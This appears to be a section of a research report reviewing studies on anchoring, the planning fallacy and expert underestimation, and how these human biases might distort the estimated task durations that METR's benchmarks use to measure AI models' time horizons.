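Telling people about anchoring reduces it somewhat. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested 410 developers from 15 companies. They asked half whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and the other half whether they had written fewer than 200. All then estimated their actual rate.

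The two groups' estimates differed by 1.19 standard deviations, a large effect. Among developers who had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases, the difference was 0.72 standard deviations. In the countries that the researchers could compare, the workshop reduced the median after the high anchor from ten times the median after the low anchor (100 versus 10 lines per hour) to three times (30 versus 10).

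Shepperd and colleagues assigned the anchors at random but not the workshop, so the developers who attended it may have differed from the others in other ways. The attendees also answered immediately after the workshop, when the warning was fresh. The anchors' effect is worrying because the participants were describing work they had already done.

Feedback has had mixed results. In Connolly and Dean's experiment, student programmers gave ranges they were 98% sure of, but only 60% of the ranges contained the actual time. Training raised this to about 70%. SiP's developers barely improved in ten years of weekly comparisons. In Gren and Berntsson Svensson's last experiment, two of the teams reacted to finishing early, but their next estimates were also poor. One planned 30% more work for the next period and still overestimated by 46%. The other became more optimistic, finished only 20 of 25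 requirements and needed another 150 hours for the rest. Both teams knew that their estimates had been wrong but not why, so they couldn't tell how much to correct them.

Comparing a task with a finished one looks more promising, because the estimate starts from a measured time. METR already does this when an untimed task belongs to a family with baselines. But Jørgensen found in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort* that comparing one task with another can distort judgments of how similar they are and lead to overoptimistic estimates. The finished task can also act as an anchor. A researcher estimating a 5×5 crossword may add too little to the measured time for a 3×3 puzzle, or subtract too little from the time for a 10×10 one.

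### Which conditions apply to benchmarks?

People who estimate benchmark durations do encounter some of these conditions, but nobody has measured how much the conditions affect them.

| Condition | Does it occur in benchmarks? | Is there evidence that it moved the durations? |
|---|---|---|
| A set of time brackets to choose from | Yes, for SWE-bench Verified's annotators | No |
| Example durations shown before the estimate | Yes, for language models in BRIDGE and in Peters's study | Only from experiments on other tasks |
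| An eight-hour limit on paid attempts | Yes, at METR, whose researchers also made estimates | No |
| Pay that depends on the reported hours | Yes, for one HCAST task | No |
| A target length that the author was asked to meet | Conjecture | No |
| A harder version of the task in view | Likely in some HCAST families | No |

Suppose the eight-hour limit pulls every estimate 40% of the way towards eight hours on a log scale, as the stronger anchors did in the experiments with professionals. An estimate of 2 hours would become about 3.5 hours, and an estimate of 24 hours would become about 15.5. The twelvefold difference between them would shrink to less than fivefold.

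On a scale made only of such estimates, progress would look slower than it was. If the best models' horizons doubled every four months, they would seem to double every 6.7 months. Noise in the estimates exaggerates the differences between tasks, which makes progress look faster, so the two errors could partly cancel.

A pull of 40% is probably too high for METR's researchers. The participants in these experiments saw the anchor just before they answered, and most knew little about the work beyond a short description. A researcher who has read the solution and watched someone attempt the task has much better evidence to weigh against a familiar number.

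## The planning fallacy and predictions of other people's times

An anchor can push an estimate in either direction, but the planning fallacy makes estimates too short. If the fallacy affects benchmarks, the estimated tasks would take people longer than listed, and models' real time horizons would be longer than reported. However, most of the evidence comes from people who predicted when they would finish their own work, whereas a task author predicts how long a stranger will need.

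### Plans and track records

The term "planning fallacy" comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that they published as a paper in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. An older study had found the same bias in engineers' estimates for power-station repairs. Wishful thinking explains some of these errors, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

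Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to what they called the internal approach, in which planners usually focus on the parts of the project at hand. For example, a building will open on time if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Planners leave out each problem because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be large. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners who add a margin for delays seldom add enough, because they stay too close to their original estimate.

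A forecaster using the external approach ignores the details of the project and estimates its duration from how long similar projects usually take. This estimate includes the delays that strikes and storms caused in earlier projects, even if nobody can predict which problem will come next.

### A five-step correction

Few people would want to throw away everything they know about a particular case, so Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine it with the record of similar ones:

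1. Choose a reference class, a set of similar finished cases.
2. Find or estimate the average outcome in that class and how much the outcomes vary.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate of the new case.
4. Judge how closely such estimates follow the outcomes, as a correlation r.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = average + r × (intuitive estimate − average)

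The last step is necessary because people tend to match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of others will predict sales in the top 5%, even though sales are hard to predict.

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The expert can tell which of two books will sell better 80% of the time. They turn this into a correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a corrected estimate of 8,800 copies. They call the conversion crude, and it probably corrects too much. If estimates and outcomes follow bell curves, someone who ranks 80% of pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.8, and the corrected estimate would be about 10,500.

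The same procedure works for task durations on a log scale. Suppose an author estimates 16 hours for a task, similar timed tasks have a geometric mean of 4 hours, and r is 0.6. The corrected duration is 4 × (16/4)^0.6, or 9.2 hours. If the similar tasks had typically taken 32 hours, the correction would raise the estimate to 21 hours. The procedure can lengthen or shorten an estimate because it doesn't assume that estimates are too short. It usually shortens the longest estimates in a mixed suite.

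On a log scale, the range for a single task should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for its class, where r is the correlation between estimated and actual times. An r of 0.6, which is enough to rank most pairs of tasks correctly, narrows the range by only a fifth. If 80% of similar tasks took between 1 and 16 hours, a new task estimated at about 9 hours would then have an 80% range of about 3 to 28 hours.

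The formula assumes that intuitive estimates vary as much as the outcomes. Noisy estimates can vary more, and when they do, they need a larger correction. In the earlier example of a task estimated at 24 hours, r is 0.82, so the formula would give 13.5 hours instead of 8.4.

For benchmarks, the harder problem is finding a reference class. A narrow class fits the task better but contains fewer examples. A family of HCAST tasks may have only one or two timed tasks, while the whole collection has many timed tasks but hardly any long ones, so the tasks that most need a reference class don't have a good one.

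Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way to correct estimates for projects that have no close precedent. Even when two development projects are too different to compare their costs, it makes sense to compare how far each went over budget, because that depends on how realistic planners are. The benchmark equivalent is the ratio of measured time to estimated time. If baseliners typically took 1.5 times as long as task authors had predicted, METR could multiply an author's estimate for an untimed task by 1.5, even if no timed task resembled it. The ratio could be different for long tasks, though, and there are few measured times from which to calculate it.

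Kahneman and Tversky proposed the procedure before anyone had systematically tested it. The best-known later experiments tested their explanation of the bias more than the procedure itself.

### Students who finished late

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses when they would submit them. The students gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible.

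| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 1.6 times their best estimate and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. Even this average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

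The predictions still correlated with the actual times at 0.77, so students who expected to finish later than others usually did. A supervisor who knew about the bias could have multiplied every forecast by 1.6 to get fairly useful dates.

The bias also appeared for everyday jobs, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. In a second study, students chose tasks they meant to complete within a week. They expected to finish their academic projects in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% certain, on average, of meeting these predictions, but only 37% did.

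Buehler and colleagues had other students say their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for the work, 3% concerned possible problems and 1% concerned problems with earlier assignments. This fits the internal approach well, although students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time.

All these predictions were about completion dates. A thesis can be late because the writing takes more hours than expected, or because the student spends two weeks on something else. Benchmark durations count only working time, so time spent on other things wouldn't affect them.

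### Linking past work to the present task

If people neglect their own record, reminding them of it should make their predictions more accurate. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial to finish within one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that could happen.

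In another experiment, 123 new participants predicted when the students in the unprompted group would finish. These observers saw the student's own prediction and deadline, plus the student's plans, past record or both.

| Who made the prediction | Predicted | Actual | Average error, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without a prompt | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days |
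| Students who linked past work to the tutorial | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Observers | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 2.7 days |

Recalling past experiences had almost no effect by itself. Students who also connected those experiences to the new assignment were no longer too optimistic on average, but their individual predictions were no more accurate. Some had become too pessimistic, which offset those who were still too optimistic. The exercise also asked students to imagine a late finish, and Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that this alone might have produced the effect.

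The tutorial took only about an hour, so students who missed their predictions by more than a day must have mainly misjudged when they would do it, rather than how long it would take. This is the clearest reason to doubt that a bias in predicted completion dates implies an equal bias in predicted working hours.

Predictions based entirely on memory would also have been inaccurate. The students recalled typically finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment three to five days before it.

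### Ignoring the past or misremembering it

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie offered a different explanation in *Underestimating the duration of future events* (2005). People may use their memories of earlier tasks, but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. For example, someone who spent eight hours on a job but remembers spending six might predict six hours for the next one, which would be an underestimate if it also takes eight.

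If people mispredict durations because they neglect accurate memories, they need help applying those memories, but if the memories are wrong, more reflection won't help and they need recorded times. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) gave people information about actual durations before they predicted how long a task would take, and predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. In one, the researchers approached people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades and told them the average time others had taken.

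This result is more encouraging for benchmarks than the students' experience with recalled deadlines, because accuracy improved and bias fell. It suggests that giving an estimator a list of measured task times works better than asking how long similar work usually takes.

In a later experiment, Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, had students count out 250 sheets of paper in stacks of ten. Students who estimated the time beforehand gave a median of 5 minutes for work that took 7. Those who estimated it afterwards gave 6 minutes for work that took 6.6. Remembered times were about 9% too short and predicted times 29% too short, so basing predictions on memories with a 9% bias would explain less than half of the prediction error. The comparison isn't decisive, because the students had only just finished the task when they recalled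 it, and remembered times may shorten further over months.

Griffin and Buehler published a comment on the memory account in 2005, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie replied with *The broad applicability of memory bias and its coexistence with the planning fallacy*. The two explanations are compatible, because a person can ignore one bad experience and misremember another. A bias in remembered hours also doesn't explain why a student starts a one-hour tutorial a day late.

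Thomas (2004), in *Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Task Completion Time Estimates*, found that people estimated a task more accurately after doing all or much of it themselves. This finding is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the planning fallacy in which people never draw on past experience. It also supports METR's use of QA runs, provided that someone times them.

### Why short tasks look overestimated

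People sometimes overestimate how long tasks take. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008) covers tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both before and after doing them. Psychologists call this pattern Vierordt's law, after an 1868 finding about remembered durations.

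The effect of task length also seems to hold over a much wider range of durations. The 2005 review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie covered 35 tasks. People underestimated 10 of the 18 that took less than an hour, three of the four that took between 2.4 and 16.8 hours, and 11 of the 13 that took at least a day. But the longest, the theses in Buehler's study, took an average of 55.5 days, so some of the long tasks were long in calendar time rather than working time. The apparent effect of length could partly come from the kind of prediction people made.

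Regression towards the average can produce the same pattern without any optimism. Suppose people are unsure how long a task will take, so they keep their estimates close to a familiar length m:

log(estimate) = log m + b × (log t − log m)

Here t is the true duration, and b is between 0 and 1. If m is one hour and b is 0.8, people typically estimate a five-minute task at about eight minutes and an eight-hour task at 5.3 hours. They overestimate tasks shorter than an hour and underestimate longer ones.

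The point at which people switch from overestimating to underestimating durations depends on the task. This crossover was at about two minutes in the 2008 experiments, but for the two tasks in Roy and colleagues' 2012 experiment, the fitted line for predictions crosses zero error at about 5.4 minutes. The difference suggests that two minutes isn't a fixed limit of human judgment. METR's baselines on SWE-bench Verified don't fit a fixed limit either, because annotators underestimated several issues that they had labeled as taking less than 15 minutes.

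Some of the pattern is arithmetic. If two people each expect to need seven minutes, and one takes five and the other ten, the faster person has overestimated and the slower one has underestimated. A plot of the ratio of estimated to actual time against actual time will therefore slope downward, even if people's estimates are unrelated to their own speed.

In the SiP and CESAW records, developers usually underestimated the tasks that turned out longest, but their very long estimates were usually too high. Evidence that people underestimate long tasks therefore doesn't justify raising every long estimate.

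### Predicting for someone else

Observers in Buehler's study predicted that other students would finish later than they actually did, which suggests that the planning fallacy disappears or reverses when people predict for others. Observers were about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems. When they had the student's past record, they also paid much more attention to it than the student did. Observers who saw only the student's plans still predicted a later finish than the student did, so better use of the record can't explain the whole difference.

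Other studies found less contrast between predictions for oneself and predictions for others. Roy and colleagues describe five that compared the two. In the two that found people more optimistic about themselves, including Buehler's, participants predicted when a task would be finished. In the other three, they predicted how long a task would take, and the bias was the same for both kinds of prediction. In one of these three, Byram (1997), people gave similar estimates for themselves and for an average person. In another, Jørgensen (2004), people who were going to work on a software project predicted its duration more accurately than outsiders did, but neither group was more biased than the other.

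Roy and colleagues then tested the comparison more directly by seating students in pairs and tossing a coin to decide who would do a task and who would watch. Before the work began, both students privately predicted how long it would take. Half the pairs counted paper, and the others looked for spelling mistakes in a one-page story.

| Task | Prediction by the person doing it | Prediction by the observer | Actual time |
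|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paper | 5.0 min | 4.0 min | 7.0 min |
| Finding spelling mistakes | 5.5 min | 6.0 min | 4.0 min |

(All figures are medians.)

People doing the work and observers both underestimated how long the counting would take and overestimated the proofreading, with no significant difference in bias between the two groups. Observers were worse at telling fast people from slow ones. The correlation between predicted and actual time, averaged over the two tasks, was 0.38 for people doing the work and about zero for observers.

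Observers' main disadvantage matters little here because METR wants a typical time, so a task author doesn't need to know whether a particular baseliner is fast or slow. But the experiment gives no reason to expect observers to avoid a bias that comes from the task itself.

The difference between dates and working hours could explain most of the disagreement between these studies. Observers may predict later dates because they expect other people to procrastinate, while having no better idea than anyone else of how long the work takes. But the tasks in Roy and colleagues' experiment took only minutes, and nobody has run the same comparison on work that takes days.

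### When the predictor already knows how

Unlike these observers, task authors know the answer. In 1999 Pamela Hinds tested whether people skilled at a task can predict how long beginners will take. The tasks involved a cell phone, which was still unfamiliar to many people, and a Lego model. The phone task included saving and erasing voicemail messages, according to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training. People underestimated the time beginners needed, and the more expert they were, the further their estimates fell short.

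Hinds then tried to correct the experts by having them think back to when they were learning the skill themselves, or by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither method improved their predictions.

Roy and colleagues report that Hinds's participants also remembered their own first attempts as shorter than they had been, so asking experts to recall how they learned would give them another figure that was too low. This finding supports the memory account more strongly than the paper-counting experiment does, because the participants were using older memories from before they became skilled.

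The list of problems should have helped if experts had just forgotten that things go wrong. Experts also divided the phone task into as many steps as beginners did, so they apparently knew what had to happen but misjudged how hard each part would be for someone new. A benchmark author could list every step and still make the same mistake, so checking for missing steps may not be enough.

General advice about bias is unlikely to solve this either. Mohanani and colleagues cite Baruch Fischhoff's ranking of remedies, in which the first three steps are warning people that a bias may exist, telling them its direction, and giving them personal feedback. These rarely work, and the next step, extended training, can be very expensive. Fischhoff's alternative is to change the task instead of the person. For benchmarks, that could mean asking someone who hasn't seen the solution to make the estimate.

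It isn't certain how far Hinds's result applies. None of the later studies that Roy and colleagues discuss repeated Hinds's design, and the observers in their own experiments had no special expertise. Also, METR's baseliners aren't beginners. They know the field and lack only the author's knowledge of the particular problem, so the author may have less to overlook than Hinds's experts did.

### How a known solution shortens an estimate

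That particular knowledge can still make a large difference. Suppose a bug has four plausible causes, only one of which is real, and each takes an hour to investigate. The author knows which one is real and may estimate one hour. Baseliners who investigate the causes in random order are equally likely to take one, two, three or four hours. The geometric mean of these times is 2.2 hours, so the author's estimate is too short by a factor of 2.2, even though it is right for the time needed to investigate the real cause.

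METR's rules for baselines can hide part of this error. If each cause takes three hours to investigate, half the baseliners will find the right one after three or six hours, within the eight hours they are paid for. The others will run out of time, and METR doesn't count failed attempts. The measured duration will be 4.2 hours, when it would have been 6.6 hours without the limit, so an author's estimate of three hours will look too short by a factor of only 1.4.

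As with any bias, the effect on the doubling time depends on whether the error grows with task length. If long projects offer more ways to go wrong, or if an early mistake forces people to redo later work, authors will underestimate long tasks by more than short ones, and progress will look slower than it was.

Knowing the solution can also lengthen an estimate. An author who built several traps into a task may expect every solver to fall into each one, though many experienced people won't. A solver may also find a simpler method than the author's, in which case even the author's own working time would be too long an estimate.

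### Does the planning fallacy apply to task authors?

The planning fallacy would make benchmark durations too short only if it affected estimates of working time. The surveys of software projects found average overruns of 30–40% in cost or effort, which suggests that it sometimes does. SiP's records provide less support, since tasks were overestimated about as often as they were underestimated. The large errors in Buehler's studies were in completion dates rather than working time. This part of the argument is plausible for large projects but weak for tasks of a few hours.

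For the planning fallacy to affect researchers' estimates, it would also have to apply when people predict someone else's time, and some of its causes probably don't. In 1997 Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald found that people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier filing dates than people who didn't, but filed no sooner. This suggests people predict what they would like to happen. A task author has less reason to want a baseliner to finish quickly, and may even prefer the task to look hard. But authors can still imagine the work going smoothly. The studies of how much time tasks need, including Roy's, found that people were about as biased when predicting others' times as their own.

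The planning fallacy would apply to these estimates only if estimators relied on a mental picture of how the task would go instead of on finished tasks. That may describe an author writing down a first guess. Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a case could keep people from seeing the relevance of similar ones, and few people know a task in more detail than its author. The description fits METR's later estimates less well, because researchers could use QA runs and the measured times of related tasks, though they had few measured times for the longest tasks.

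Even if all this holds, the final estimate may not be too short, because other factors could lengthen it by as much or more. A METR researcher who reviews an author's figure is like Buehler's observers, who saw students' predictions and added three days when a little over one would have been enough. The researcher may also have watched several baseliners fail, which is a good reason to raise an estimate but doesn't show by how much. The tasks with the longest estimates also include many that people overestimated by chance, even if authors underestimate on average.

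Hinds's result is a better reason than the planning fallacy to expect authors' estimates to be too short, because it concerns people who know how to do a task predicting how long it will take people who don't. It applies most clearly to an author's first guess, before anyone else has tried the task. No published work compares such guesses with the times baseliners later took. METR's comparison of estimates with baselines doesn't separate authors from other estimators or give an average log error for either group.
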